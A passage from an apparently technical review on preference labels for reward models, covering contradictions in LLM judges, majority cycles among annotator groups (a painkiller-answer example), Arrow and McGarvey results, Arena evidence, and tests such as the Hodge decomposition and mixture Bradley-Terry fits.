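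Xu and colleagues recommend comparing every pair of models and fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the results. This raised the correlation with Arena's ranking from 0.81 to 0.85 without a correction for length, and from 0.95 to 0.96 with one. Both gains are much smaller than the gain from the length correction, although using a style-adjusted reference ranking favors that correction. Comparing every pair requires many comparisons, so the researchers developed a tournament that places a new model with a few well-chosen ones. For a list of 20 models, it needs five comparisons instead of 19 and produces nearly the same ranking.

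### Judging answers that are nearly alike

Judges contradict themselves much more often when the responses are similar in quality. Feng and colleagues measured this with 650 questions and six answers to each. The answers came from six models of very different ability in the easy version, and all from Gemini-2.5-Flash in the hard version. The hard version resembles training, where developers often use judges to choose among several outputs of the same model.

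Each judge compared all 15 pairs of answers to a question, with each pair shown in both orders. Gemini-2.5-Pro gave conflicting verdicts on 7% of the easy pairs and 25% of the hard ones. According to the paper's abstract, GPT-5 also failed in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, but the detailed results give a rate of 43.6% for GPT-5-Chat. GPT-5-Chat's scores agreed with its direct comparisons on 78% of the easy pairs but only 42% of the hard ones.

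Feng and colleagues also calculated how many of the 30 verdicts on each question would have to change to fit a ranking, with ties allowed. On the hard questions, the average was 4.1 for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 6.7 for GPT-5-Chat. This mostly measures the same contradictions again, although they present it as a test of whether a judge's preferences as a whole make sense. Every pair with conflicting verdicts needs at least one change, which accounts for about 3.8 of the changes for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 6.5 for GPT-5-Chat, leaving few for cycles or broken ties. Some conflicting pairs may hide a cycle, though, because the ranking can adopt whichever of the two verdicts fits.

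The researchers ran a similar test with 20 graduate students, giving the two orders of each pair to different students. The choices conflicted on 14.5% of the easy pairs and 33.2% of the hard ones. The researchers conclude that human judgment is also inconsistent, but these figures measure disagreement between people. They don't measure whether a student would have made the same choice twice, so they aren't comparable with a model's disagreement with itself.

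Feng and colleagues propose that model judges contradict themselves because they use different criteria for different pairs of answers to the same question. They had a judge write its criteria once per question and apply them to every pair, which reduced conflicting verdicts by 16%. This supports the explanation, but most of the contradictions remained. A judge might also mix several orderings, as Chawla and colleagues suggest for language models in general.

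More reasoning doesn't reliably make model judges better. In Feng and colleagues' tests, gpt-oss-120b became slightly more consistent when it reasoned for longer. Xu and colleagues found that asking a judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but produced more non-transitive preferences. Wang, Song and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Its preferences were non-transitive in 45% of sets of four, compared with 20% for the ordinary version. They suspect that training on mathematics damaged its ability to judge.

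### Do contradictions on close pairs matter?

Brocai and Becker argue that developers worry too much about overall consistency. They say contradictions between nearly equal items do little harm to a ranking, while errors on pairs that are far apart do a lot.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, when two items differ by a score of 3, the penalty for a label is about 0.05 if the better item wins and 3.05 if it loses. When they differ by 0.1, the penalties are 0.64 and 0.74. The two penalties always differ by the score gap, so a reversed label on a close pair is only slightly less likely than a correct one. Random reversals on close pairs also tend to cancel out over many comparisons. A judge that reverses a pair with a large score gap has probably misjudged one of the items, and the same mistake is likely to affect that item's other comparisons.

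A first test used simulated judges that all agreed with human choices on 60% of pairs but erred on different pairs. Judges that erred mostly on distant pairs recovered the human ranking much less accurately than judges that erred mostly on close pairs. The agreement rate alone would not have distinguished these judges.

The paper then compared the six real judges with human ratings of 200 school texts and 200 essays. Gemma-3-4B gave the same answer in both orders of the two texts for only 22% of the pairs of school texts, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. But the rankings derived from the two judges correlated similarly with the human ranking, at 0.68 and 0.69.

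Across all six judges and both sets of texts, consistency on distant pairs correlated at 0.90 with the accuracy of the ranking. The correlation was 0.56 (not statistically significant) for overall consistency and only 0.25 for consistency on close pairs.

With only 12 data points, a correlation of 0.56 could reflect a true value anywhere from about 0 to above 0.8, so the result doesn't show that overall consistency is useless. The points also aren't independent, since each judge appears twice. The published figures give a correlation between overall consistency and accuracy of about 0.83 for the essays alone and about 0.37 for the school texts. The finding about distant pairs is more convincing because it holds within each set of texts, but both sets come from education and all six judges are small models. Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs matter more when comparing leading models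 of similar ability.

Their argument is also weaker for judges that make the same kind of error on every close pair. Brocai and Becker describe a judge that is right about clear differences but picks the longer text when two are nearly equal. They consider it much better than a judge with the opposite faults, and they are probably right when the items being ranked differ widely in quality. But a developer who collects labels on several outputs of the same model may have few pairs that differ that much, so many of the labels could reflect a preference for length.

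## Can labels pooled from people with different values define one ordering?

Pooled labels can fail to define an ordering even when every annotator has a complete, stable ranking of the outputs and always reports it truthfully, because the majority preferences can form a cycle.

### Three coherent groups, one cycle

A user asks a chatbot how much of a common painkiller is safe to take. Response A is a long answer with the dose and a list of warnings. Response B gives only the dose, in one line. Response C tells the user, in one line, to ask a pharmacist. Three groups of labellers rank the responses differently.

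| What the group wants | Share of labellers | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of information | 40% | A | B | C |
| A short answer | 35% | B | C | A |
| Little risk of harm | 25% | C | A | B |

The third group ranks A above B because a dose with warnings is safer than one without. The first and third groups, 65% of labellers, prefer A to B. The first and second, 75%, prefer B to C. The second and third, 60%, prefer C to A. No ranking matches all three majorities.

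The majority relation places one response above another when more than half of the labellers prefer it. Here the relation is a cycle, although each labeller's own preferences are transitive. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox for voters and candidates in 1785. Collecting more labels from the same population doesn't remove the cycle. If a dataset keeps only the majority's choice for each pair, its three labels look like those of a single labeller with inconsistent preferences.

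A cycle like this needs at least three different rankings, so two camps with opposite rankings can't produce one, however strongly they disagree. Any two majorities of the same labellers share at least one person, because each contains more than half of them. If one majority prefers A to B and another prefers B to C, someone belongs to both and ranks the options A, B, C. A third majority prefers C to A, so by the same reasoning someone else ranks them B, C, A and another person ranks them C, A, B.

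*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that these three rankings form a cycle when each group makes up less than half of the population. Each majority in the example is made up of two of the groups. If the first group grew to 55%, it would outvote the other two on A against C, and the majority preferences would match its ranking of A, then B, then C.

A small panel will often miss the cycle. If three labellers drawn at random compare all three pairs, their majority choices form a cycle only when one labeller comes from each group, which happens 21% of the time. Otherwise at least two of them share a ranking, and the majority choices follow it. With five labellers, the chance of a cycle rises to only 34%.

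### Any pattern of majorities is possible

In 1953 David McGarvey proved that any pattern of majority preferences can come from voters who each have a complete ranking. His proof adds two voters for each pair of options. To make A beat B, the first voter ranks A first, B second and the other options after them in any order. The second ranks the other options in the reverse order, followed by A and then B. Both prefer A to B, but they disagree on every other pair, so their votes on those pairs cancel out. Repeating this for each pair produces the whole pattern.

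A majority cycle in a dataset therefore never proves that any individual labeller was inconsistent. But the theorem only shows what is possible. For ten options, McGarvey's method uses 90 voters to settle all 45 pairs, each by 46 votes to 44. Larger majorities can also form cycles, but if every voter is consistent, the majorities in a cycle of three can't all exceed two thirds, and those in a cycle of five can't all exceed 80%. Regenwetter and colleagues applied the same limit to a single person's choices.

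Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, published in the early 1950s, goes beyond majority voting to cover every rule that turns any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. Arrow required that if everyone ranks A above B, the collective ranking does too, and that the collective order of A and B depend only on how individuals order those two. He proved that any rule meeting both requirements makes one person a dictator, whose preferences always prevail.

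Developers therefore can't avoid the problem by replacing majority voting with another rule that treats each pair separately. But Arrow's theorem doesn't imply that a particular set of labels contains a cycle, or that cycles are common. It also leaves open rules that don't treat each pair separately, such as averaging each option's ranks. The drawback of averaging ranks is that adding one option can reverse the order of others, as Gordienko and colleagues demonstrated by adding a single language model to a comparison.

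### When a reward model can match the majority

A narrower question is whether a reward model can rank every pair of responses as the majority does. Liu, Long and colleagues answer it for any finite set of responses to a prompt in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), accepted by the Annals of Statistics. They require only that the response a majority prefers gets the higher reward, by any margin, so the result covers far more than Bradley-Terry reward models.

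Under this definition, suitable rewards exist exactly when the majority relation has no cycle. A cycle rules them out, as it does for a single judge. If there is no cycle and no pair is tied, the majority relation is a ranking, and any rewards that follow its order are suitable.

Liu and colleagues assume no ties, which holds if an odd number of labellers each report a strict ranking. With ties, rewards could still match every majority as long as the majorities form no cycle, but they might have to be higher for one of two options that split labellers evenly. For example, if majorities prefer A to B and B to C, but labellers split evenly between A and C, A must still get a higher reward than C.

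The researchers also prove that, without ties, any cycle contains a cycle of three responses. In a cycle of four, for example, A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. A developer who has majority choices for every pair therefore only needs to check groups of three for cycles.

### How likely is a cycle?

The simplest calculation of the chance of a cycle assumes that each voter is equally likely to have any ranking. Three options can be ranked in six ways, so three voters have 216 possible combinations of rankings. A cycle can run in two directions, and for each direction there are six ways to assign the required rankings to the voters, so 12 of the 216 combinations produce a cycle. That is 1 in 18, or about 5.6%. With very many voters, the chance rises to about 8.8%.

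The frequency of cycles depends on how the population is modelled. Liu and colleagues treated every possible division of a population among the six rankings as equally likely, instead of drawing voters one by one, and found that about 6% of those divisions produced a cycle. None of these figures estimates how often real labellers produce a cycle, because real preferences don't follow either random model.

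The chance of a cycle grows with the number of responses. Suppose three labellers rank 30 responses at random. The responses can be divided into ten groups of three, each with a 1 in 18 chance of a cycle, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 43%. With 300 responses it is more than 99%. Liu and colleagues prove that with three or more labellers the chance approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. Two labellers can't produce a cycle, because a cycle needs at least three different rankings.

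Their more general result allows some responses to be more popular than others. It uses what they call the Luce model, which gives each response a positive weight. A labeller picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then picks a second from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. If the weights are 3, 2 and 1, the chance of ranking the responses in that order is 3/6 × 2/3, or one third. The cycle result still holds if labellers draw their rankings independently, the weights stay within fixed limits, and the number of labellers stays the same as responses are added.

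In this model, though, the cycles come from having few labellers, not from groups with different values. Every labeller draws a ranking from the same weights, and the chance of ranking one response above another is the first response's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the logarithm of the weight as the score, so a reward model could represent the population's preferences perfectly.

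With weights of 3, 2 and 1, for example, the first response should beat the second 60% of the time and the third 75% of the time, and the second should beat the third 67% of the time. A panel of three labellers would produce a cycle about 3% of the time, and a panel of a thousand almost never would. In the painkiller example, however, a larger panel is more likely to show the cycle.

### Does one cycle matter?

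The chance of at least one cycle grows with the number of responses, but it is a poor measure of how much of the majority relation is cyclic. If three labellers rank 30 responses at random, about 1 in 18 of the 4,060 groups of three responses will be cyclic on average, and that share is the same for 300 responses. A ranking may still be a good summary if the cycles are few or involve responses that labellers find almost equally good.

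A developer who needs only the best response can ignore a cycle among worse ones. *Outer Diversity of Condorcet Domains* (2026), a paper on voting theory, notes that there can be a Condorcet winner, an option that a majority prefers to each of the others, even when the majority relation isn't transitive. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three responses form a cycle, but 53%, 52% and 51% of labellers prefer a fourth response to each of the three, respectively.

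The same researchers prove that a Condorcet winner also becomes less likely as the number of responses grows. With three labellers, the chance is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of responses, so 100 times as many responses would make a Condorcet winner about a tenth as likely. But a response can beat thousands of others and still not be a Condorcet winner because it loses to one close rival. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that labellers typically rank only a few responses, but large numbers are still relevant because a reward model assigns a reward to every possible output.

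Some kinds of disagreement also rule out cycles. In 1948 Duncan Black showed that majority preferences form no cycle when every voter's preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options can be placed along a line and each voter likes them less the further they are on either side of a favorite point. Gordienko and colleagues use the same condition for criteria.

Length could be such a line. Suppose one response is short, one medium and one long, and each labeller has an ideal length. Some will rank the short one last and others the long one, but nobody will rank the medium one last. As shown above, a cycle of three requires someone to hold each of the three rankings, so each response must be somebody's last choice. Even complete disagreement about length therefore can't produce a cycle by itself.

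Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which suggests that many conflicts could be harmless in this sense. But responses also differ in format, caution and accuracy. In the painkiller example, the short-answer group judges by length and the risk-averse group by safety, so no single line fits them all. In *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, Makhijani and Ugander (2018) show that three scales are enough to produce cycles of any length and strength. In their model, each item has a separate score on each scale, and the item that wins on most scales wins the comparison.

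Real elections seem to contain few cycles. In a 2014 review, Adrian Van Deemen counted them in 25 of 265 elections, about 9%, and this may be too high because researchers are more likely to report an election with a cycle than one without. But elections are only a rough guide to preference labels. They usually have few candidates, and voters can often place them from left to right, whereas two responses can differ in many ways that have no common scale.

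### Few measurements from human labels

Almost no one has published cycle rates for human preferences among several responses to one prompt. Many datasets compare only two responses to each prompt, so they can't contain such a cycle. *LFQA-HP-1M* contains 1.3 million human preferences, but Jahan and colleagues reported cycle rates only for model judges. Nearly all of their human data comes from comments on Reddit and Stack Exchange. A comment counts as preferred if it was posted later than another but scored higher. Each comment has one score, so these labels can't form a cycle, whatever the voters thought.

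Most of the available evidence comes from Arena, where people enter a prompt and vote between two models' responses. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) found a cycle among three early open models (GPT4All 13B Snoozy, RWKV-4 Raven 14B and ChatGLM 6B) in 33,000 Arena conversations with 20 models. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports a violation of transitivity among the same three models in Arena votes, so the two papers probably describe the same cycle. The 2026 paper still finds that one of the models it selected beats all the others.

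Chance could explain it, because twenty models make 190 pairs and the dataset averages only about 174 conversations per pair, including ties. *Game Arena* (2026), which compares language models by having them play games, reports cycles among eight models in the deception game Werewolf that appeared with fewer games and disappeared in the full set of 31,472. Those are game results rather than human preferences, but sample size has the same effect on both.

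Larger samples of Arena votes suggest that cycles play a small part. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analyzed 1.8 million votes on 129 models and found that statistical models that allow for cycles predicted new votes hardly any better than those that don't. But closely related models had more lopsided results than their Bradley-Terry scores implied. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the 7,797 decisive votes between them, while their results against other models implied 60.3%.

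A correction for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard. It stretches the score gap between related models but never reverses it, so it can't create a cycle. Bakshi and colleagues suggest that differences between voters could be one cause. For instance, voters may disagree about a style that two related models share, which affects those models' results against other models but not against each other. Another possibility is that people simply find similar responses easier to compare, and we can't tell from the votes which explanation is right.

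Arena's votes could contain cycles between responses to individual prompts even if they contained no cycles between models. Each result between two models pools thousands of prompts, and the cycles on different prompts may cancel out. Conversely, the mix of prompts could produce a cycle between models even if all voters had the same values. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), which looks for cyclic patterns in Arena votes, makes a similar point about pooling prompts and annotators.

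The shortage of reported cycles is also weak evidence that majority preferences are transitive. Toyoda (2026) points out in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* that failing to find a violation may only mean that there is too little data. In the Arena release used for *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, 64 models make 2,016 possible pairs, but only 74 remained after the researchers required at least 100 decisive votes per pair and kept the largest connected group of models.

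### Do groups of annotators have different values?

Majority cycles arise only when labellers rank outputs differently, and groups with different values are an obvious source of such differences. Researchers can look for these groups in PRISM, the dataset of conversations and ratings described earlier, because participants described their backgrounds, their values and how they want AI systems to behave before the conversations began. But PRISM averages only 20 participants per country, and *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up on personalized models, notes that the sample skews toward White, Western and English-speaking people. PRISM is therefore better suited to exploring differences between individuals than to estimating the values of whole countries.

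In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared ratings from different groups of people. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to each rate five responses to prompts about gender, using five-point scales for toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities. They then estimated the effect of each rater characteristic on the ratings while holding the others constant.

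Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants. People aged 51 to 60 rated them 40.6% less helpful than those aged 18 to 30. The statistical model estimates the odds of a higher rating, so these percentages presumably describe odds. On that reading, if a woman had a 50% chance of rating a response above a given level of toxicity, a comparable man would have a chance of about 45%.

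These results show that groups use the scales differently, but not that they prefer different responses, because the analysis estimates a single shift for each group across all the responses. Men and women may still put the responses in the same order, like the stricter and more lenient psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues. But the shifts could distort a pooled ranking if mostly women rated one response and mostly men another, which can easily happen with about three raters per response.

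People also disagreed within each group. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was 0.38 among both men and women, and between 0.33 and 0.44 in the political and ethnic groups. Knowing someone's gender, politics or ethnicity therefore does little to predict how they will rate a particular response. People who share a ranking, as in the painkiller example, may have more in common in what they want from an answer than in their demographics.

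Of the responses that the study's participants rated as emotionally aware, they also rated 20.8% as toxic and 33.5% as stereotypically biased. People who agree on which responses have these qualities could still rank the responses differently if they give the qualities different weight.

Opinion surveys provide clearer evidence of groups with opposite preferences. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which young Malaysians chose between keeping privileges for the Bumiputera, a category that includes Malays and indigenous groups, and treating all races and religions equally. Nationally, 49% favored the privileges and 48% equal treatment. But 73% of Malay respondents favored the privileges, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia favored equal treatment. If labellers applied the same values to AI responses on this subject, the majority's choice would depend heavily on who was recruited.

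### Minorities behind a transitive majority

With only two responses there can be no cycle, but nearly half the population may still disagree with the majority's choice. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers two groups of almost equal size with opposite preferences. If a developer trains a model to maximize the reward fitted to their labels, with no other constraint, it will always give the response that the slightly larger group prefers. Nash learning, an alternative that can represent cycles, gives the same result. A tiny change in the size of the groups would switch the model entirely to the other response.

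A transitive majority relation can also hide how many people rank the winner last. Suppose 60% of labellers rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them C, B, A. A 60% majority prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C, so the majority ranking is A, B, C, even though 40% of labellers rank A last.

In a second population, 20% rank the responses A, B, C, another 40% rank them B, A, C, and the remaining 40% rank them C, A, B. Again, 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer A to C. But now only 20% rank A first and nobody ranks it last. Kim and colleagues show that different mixtures of rankings can produce identical pairwise rates. Unless the dataset records which labels came from the same person, even unlimited labels can't show whether 40% of people rank A last or nobody does.

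## How can random error be told apart from a mixture of orderings?

Suppose that 65% of the labels on a pair of responses favor A over B. In one dataset, every annotator is unsure and picks A 65% of the time. In another, 65% of annotators always pick A and the rest always pick B. In both datasets, two different annotators agree 54.5% of the time (42.25% when both pick A plus 12.25% when both pick B). But if the annotators judge the pair again, those in the first dataset repeat their earlier answer 54.5% of the time, while those in the second always repeat it.

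If each person labels a pair only once and there is no record of who gave which label, the level of agreement on that pair can't distinguish random error from a mixture of orderings. Telling them apart requires repeated labels, annotator identities or labels on other pairs.

### Repeated and linked labels

Real annotators usually fall between these extremes. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people chose the same response again after three days in 68% of comparisons. We would expect this rate if each person had a favorite and picked it 80% of the time. Different annotators would then also agree in 68% of comparisons if they all had the same favorite, but in only 50% if half of them favored each response. The gap between self-agreement and agreement with others therefore measures how much annotators differ, and half of it equals the variance of their personal rates of choosing A.

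Asking people the same question again has limits as a test for random error. People who remember their first answer may repeat it to stay consistent, and someone who misunderstands the task may make the same mistake twice. A person whose ranking changes between occasions will also look like someone who makes random errors.

Developers often run model judges with little randomness, so a judge may give the same answer to the same prompt even when it barely distinguishes the responses. Swapping the order of the responses or rewording the question is a better test than repeating the prompt. But a judge may follow one ranking under one wording and a different ranking under another, and pooling its answers would then create a mixture of orderings. Developers should therefore also analyze each combination of wording and response order separately.

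Annotator identities help even without repeats, because they link one person's labels on different pairs. In the painkiller example, 65% of labellers prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A, but no labeller who compares all three pairs produces a cycle. If the same three rates came from independent random errors, about 33% of the labellers who compare all three pairs would produce one.

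When a dataset has neither repeats nor identities, the remaining evidence is how well the pooled rates on different pairs fit together.

### Cycles that arise by chance

Chance alone can produce many cycles, which makes it harder to use a cycle count to check whether labels fit a single ordering. Suppose three responses are equally good and a coin flip decides each comparison. Two of the eight equally likely outcomes are cycles, so a cycle appears 25% of the time. Among the 4,060 triads in a set of 30 equally good responses, about 1,015 would be cyclic.

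The table shows how often three responses form a cycle when a different, randomly chosen labeller gives each label.

| Source of the labels | One label per pair | Majority of 25 labels per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good responses, coin flips | 25% | 25% |
| One ordering, Bradley-Terry scores 1 apart | 13% | Under 0.1% |
| Painkiller example | 33% | 79% |

With one label per pair, the painkiller example produces cycles only slightly more often than coin flips do. With 25 labels per pair, cycles become much more common in the painkiller example and nearly vanish when there is one clear ordering. Equally good responses still form cycles a quarter of the time, because the majority of 25 coin flips is equally likely to go either way. A developer therefore needs to look at the size of the majorities as well as their direction.

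In 1940 the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed the coefficient of consistency, which equals 1 minus the ratio of the number of cyclic triads to the largest number possible. A perfect ranking scores 1. Coin flips make about a quarter of the triads cyclic on average, which is close to the maximum in a large set, so they score close to 0.

In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) used this coefficient to test three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models judged which of two homeless households was more vulnerable, or which of two emergency patients a hospital should see first. They compared about 40% of the possible pairs in three sets of households and one set of patients, each with 325 to 698 cases. The coefficients ranged from 0.79 to 0.93, so roughly 2% to 5% of triads were cyclic.

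Those rates are compatible with random error around one ordering. Under the Bradley-Terry model, three items with scores spaced 2 apart form a cycle in 2.8% of cases when each pair gets one label. Among hundreds of households, many must have scores closer than that, which makes cycles more likely.

Pokharel and colleagues argue that the errors do not follow a Bradley-Terry pattern. In their version of the model, which spaces the items evenly, the share of cyclic triads falls roughly with the square of the number of items. In their data, the share stayed about the same as the number of cases grew.

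However, they varied the number of cases by drawing random subsets from one set of comparisons. On average, a random subset has the same share of cyclic triads as the full set, whatever process produced the labels. In the evenly spaced model, by contrast, each new item extends the scale, so a typical pair becomes easier to judge. So the constant share is not evidence against Bradley-Terry.

Their distinction between consistency within a run and stability between runs is more useful. A judge that picked a ranking at random and followed it throughout a run would produce no cycles, but its ranking would change completely in the next run. A judge with fixed cyclic preferences would give the same answers every time. The researchers measured stability with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order in opposite ways. Tau ranged from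 0.85 to 0.93.

Llama-3-8B had the fewest cycles on all four datasets, while Qwen2.5-7B had the most stable rankings. On the dataset of families seeking housing, Qwen's tau was 0.93, compared with about 0.88 for the other two models. But on two of the other datasets, Qwen led the next model by about 0.001, which is too small to establish a real difference with two runs per model.

Pokharel and colleagues recommend comparing every pair in a sample of about 30 items before ranking a larger set. They say that more data will not fix the inconsistency if the coefficient is low. That is true of fixed cycles, but repeated labels on each pair will remove most cycles caused by independent random error, as the table shows.

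### Comparing labels with a simulated single ordering

A better test is whether the violations of transitivity are larger than one noisy ordering would produce. Chawla and colleagues applied such a test to seven open-weight language models, using four sets of 50 items. Given two items from a set, the models chose the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger US city or the radioactive isotope with the longer half-life. Every model compared all 1,225 pairs in each set many times, with four wordings of the instructions and both orders of the items.

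The test first calculates each item's Borda count, which is its average rate of beating the other items. It then ranks the three items in each triad by Borda count and measures how far the first item's win rate over the third falls below the minimum that strong stochastic transitivity requires. If A beats C 65% of the time and the minimum is 73%, the shortfall is 8 percentage points. The test statistic is the average shortfall over all triads.

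Some shortfall will appear by chance even with a single ordering. To estimate how much, the researchers fitted a curve that converts the gap between two items' Borda counts into a win rate. The curve can have any shape as long as the win rate never falls when the gap widens. They used it to simulate 1,000 datasets with the same number of comparisons as the real one, then counted how many had an average shortfall at least as large.

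The real shortfall was significantly larger in nearly every combination of model and task when all the answers were pooled. It stayed significantly larger when the researchers kept the wording and order fixed, so pooling different prompts can't be the whole explanation. The excess varied widely, though. In a typical fixed condition, it was about 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas, 1 point for GPT-OSS 20B on jokes and 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. A test with enough comparisons can detect an excess of 0.02 points, but one ranking would still describe those choices well.

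The measure can also miss a cycle. In the painkiller example, the Borda counts of A, B and C are 52.5%, 55% and 42.5%, so the test orders the responses B, A, C. B beats A 35% of the time, A beats C 40% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time. The last rate is the largest, so the test records no shortfall, even though the majorities form a cycle. In a larger set, comparisons with other responses could raise A's Borda count above B's. The order would then be A, B, C, and the same three rates would give a shortfall of 35 points.

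The simulation also uses an approximation. Under a single noisy ordering, win rates depend on gaps between scores, but the researchers used gaps between Borda counts instead. They justify this for items with similar scores. Two items that are far better than the rest both beat nearly everything, so their Borda counts are close even if one usually beats the other. Two mediocre items with the same small gap in Borda counts could be almost evenly matched. The fitted curve gives both pairs the same win rate, so the simulated datasets may misstate how much shortfall one ordering would produce.

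### Splitting margins into a ranking and a cycle

Another method separates the part of the data that a ranking can explain from the rest. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) adapted it from a technique in geometry and physics, and it is now often called the Hodge decomposition. It starts with a margin for each pair, such as the percentage who prefer A minus the percentage who prefer B, and finds the scores whose differences match the margins with the smallest total squared error. The cyclic part is what remains after subtracting those score differences from the margins.

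In the painkiller example, the margins around the cycle are 30, 50 and 20 points, which add up to 100. Score differences around a loop always add up to 0, so the cyclic part must account for the whole 100. With three items and equal numbers of labels per pair, that total is split equally, so the cyclic part of each margin is about 33 points and the ranking part is the remainder.

| Comparison | Margin | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
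|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 30 | −3.3 | 33.3 |
| B over C | 50 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| C over A | 20 | −13.3 | 33.3 |

The best-fitting scores are 6.7 for B, 3.3 for A and −10 for C. They rank B above A, although 65% of labellers prefer A. The part of the margins fitted by these scores is orthogonal to the cyclic part, so the two parts' sums of squares add up to the margins' total of 3,800. The cyclic part accounts for 3,333 of that, or 88%.

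When every pair has equal weight, the ranking part always gives the same order as the Borda count. Jiang and colleagues say their method generalizes that count to incomplete data, and they call the size of the leftover part a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. They stress that a large leftover isn't necessarily noise, because groups can have cyclic preferences, and so can individuals who judge by several criteria.

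The leftover divides further into inconsistencies within triads and inconsistencies that appear only around longer loops. The second kind can arise only when some comparisons are missing, as when labellers compare four responses only in a ring. If most of the leftover comes from triads, Jiang and colleagues suggest trusting the ranking on a coarse scale but not a fine one. It might place the 4th, 60th and 100th items correctly but leave the order of the 27th, 28th and 29th uncertain.

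A cyclic part produces a cycle in the majorities only if it is large enough, and Singh and Davidov (2024) work out how large in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*. Suppose the ranking part puts A ahead of B by 10 points, B ahead of C by 10 and A ahead of C by 20. A cyclic part of size x adds x to the first two margins and subtracts x from the third. If x is below 5, strong stochastic transitivity still holds. Between 5 and 20, it fails, but the majorities still rank the items A, B, C. Above 20, C beats A and the majorities form a cycle.

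*Can LLMs Rank?* describes the coefficient of consistency as a summary of the cyclic part of this decomposition, but does not compute the decomposition. The coefficient can differ considerably from the cyclic part because the coefficient does not depend on the size of each majority. In the example above, the coefficient is 1, indicating perfect consistency, for any x below 20.

Percentage margins can make perfectly consistent labels look partly cyclic. If every labeller ranks three responses in the order A, B, C, all three margins are 100 points. For the margins to add up, the one between A and C would have to be 200, which is impossible, so the decomposition gives a cyclic part of 33.3 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, log odds add up, so a developer testing that model should convert each win rate, p, to log(p / (1 − p)) before the decomposition. In the painkiller example, this changes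 the cyclic share only from 88% to 86%, so the cycle is not a product of the scale.

### Is the cyclic part larger than noise?

With a finite number of labels, the cyclic part is almost never exactly zero. In the painkiller example, the three log odds around the cycle add up to 2.12. If 25 independent labellers judged each pair, the standard error of that sum would be about 0.75, so the sum would be nearly three standard errors from zero. With five labels per pair, the standard error would be about 1.7, and a sum of 2.12 could easily arise by chance.

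In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) turn this idea into formal tests for larger sets. Their main results are for comparisons that produce a number, such as the points difference in a basketball game. They add up the squared differences between each pair's average margin and the margin predicted from the best-fitting scores, then compare the total with what random error alone would produce.

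In simulations with 30 items, 10 comparisons per pair and two overlapping cyclic triads, this test detected the cyclic part 81.8% of the time. Counting cyclic triads detected it only 7.8% of the time, barely above a 5% false-alarm rate. A version of the count that used the size of the margins reached 49.6%.

The test needs comparisons that form loops, such as A with B, B with C, and C with A. If labellers compare only A with B and B with C, some set of scores will always fit the margins exactly, whatever the labellers' real preferences. The test can also miss a few cyclic triads among a very large number of items.

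A more basic problem arises when each pair is compared only once, because the size of the random errors then can't be separated from the size of the cyclic part. Singh and Davidov can estimate the noise only if they know that cycles are confined to a small group of items, in which case they use the remaining items. A developer working with preference labels would have to choose the suspect responses before seeing the results, because any noisy dataset contains some triads that look cyclic.

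The test rejected a single set of team strengths in all nine seasons of professional basketball it was applied to, with p-values below 0.001 in eight seasons and 0.045 in the ninth. This doesn't prove that the teams had cyclic strengths, because injuries and trades change teams during a season, and pooling games from before and after a change can produce the same pattern. The same problem can arise with preference labels if the annotation guidelines or the judge model change during collection.

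### Fitting several orderings

As an alternative to a single ordering, Chawla and colleagues propose a mixture Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that a language model switches between several sets of scores, called components. For each comparison, the language model first draws a component at random, with some components more likely than others. It then either tosses a fair coin or chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, using that component's scores. The researchers allowed up to five components and estimated their scores, probabilities and coin-toss rates from the data.

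They report an effective number of components, which accounts for each component's share. Two components with equal shares count as 2, while two with shares of 90% and 10% count as about 1.4. An asterisk in the table marks a fit that failed the researchers' checks that the estimation had reached a stable answer.

| Model | Car dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
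| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
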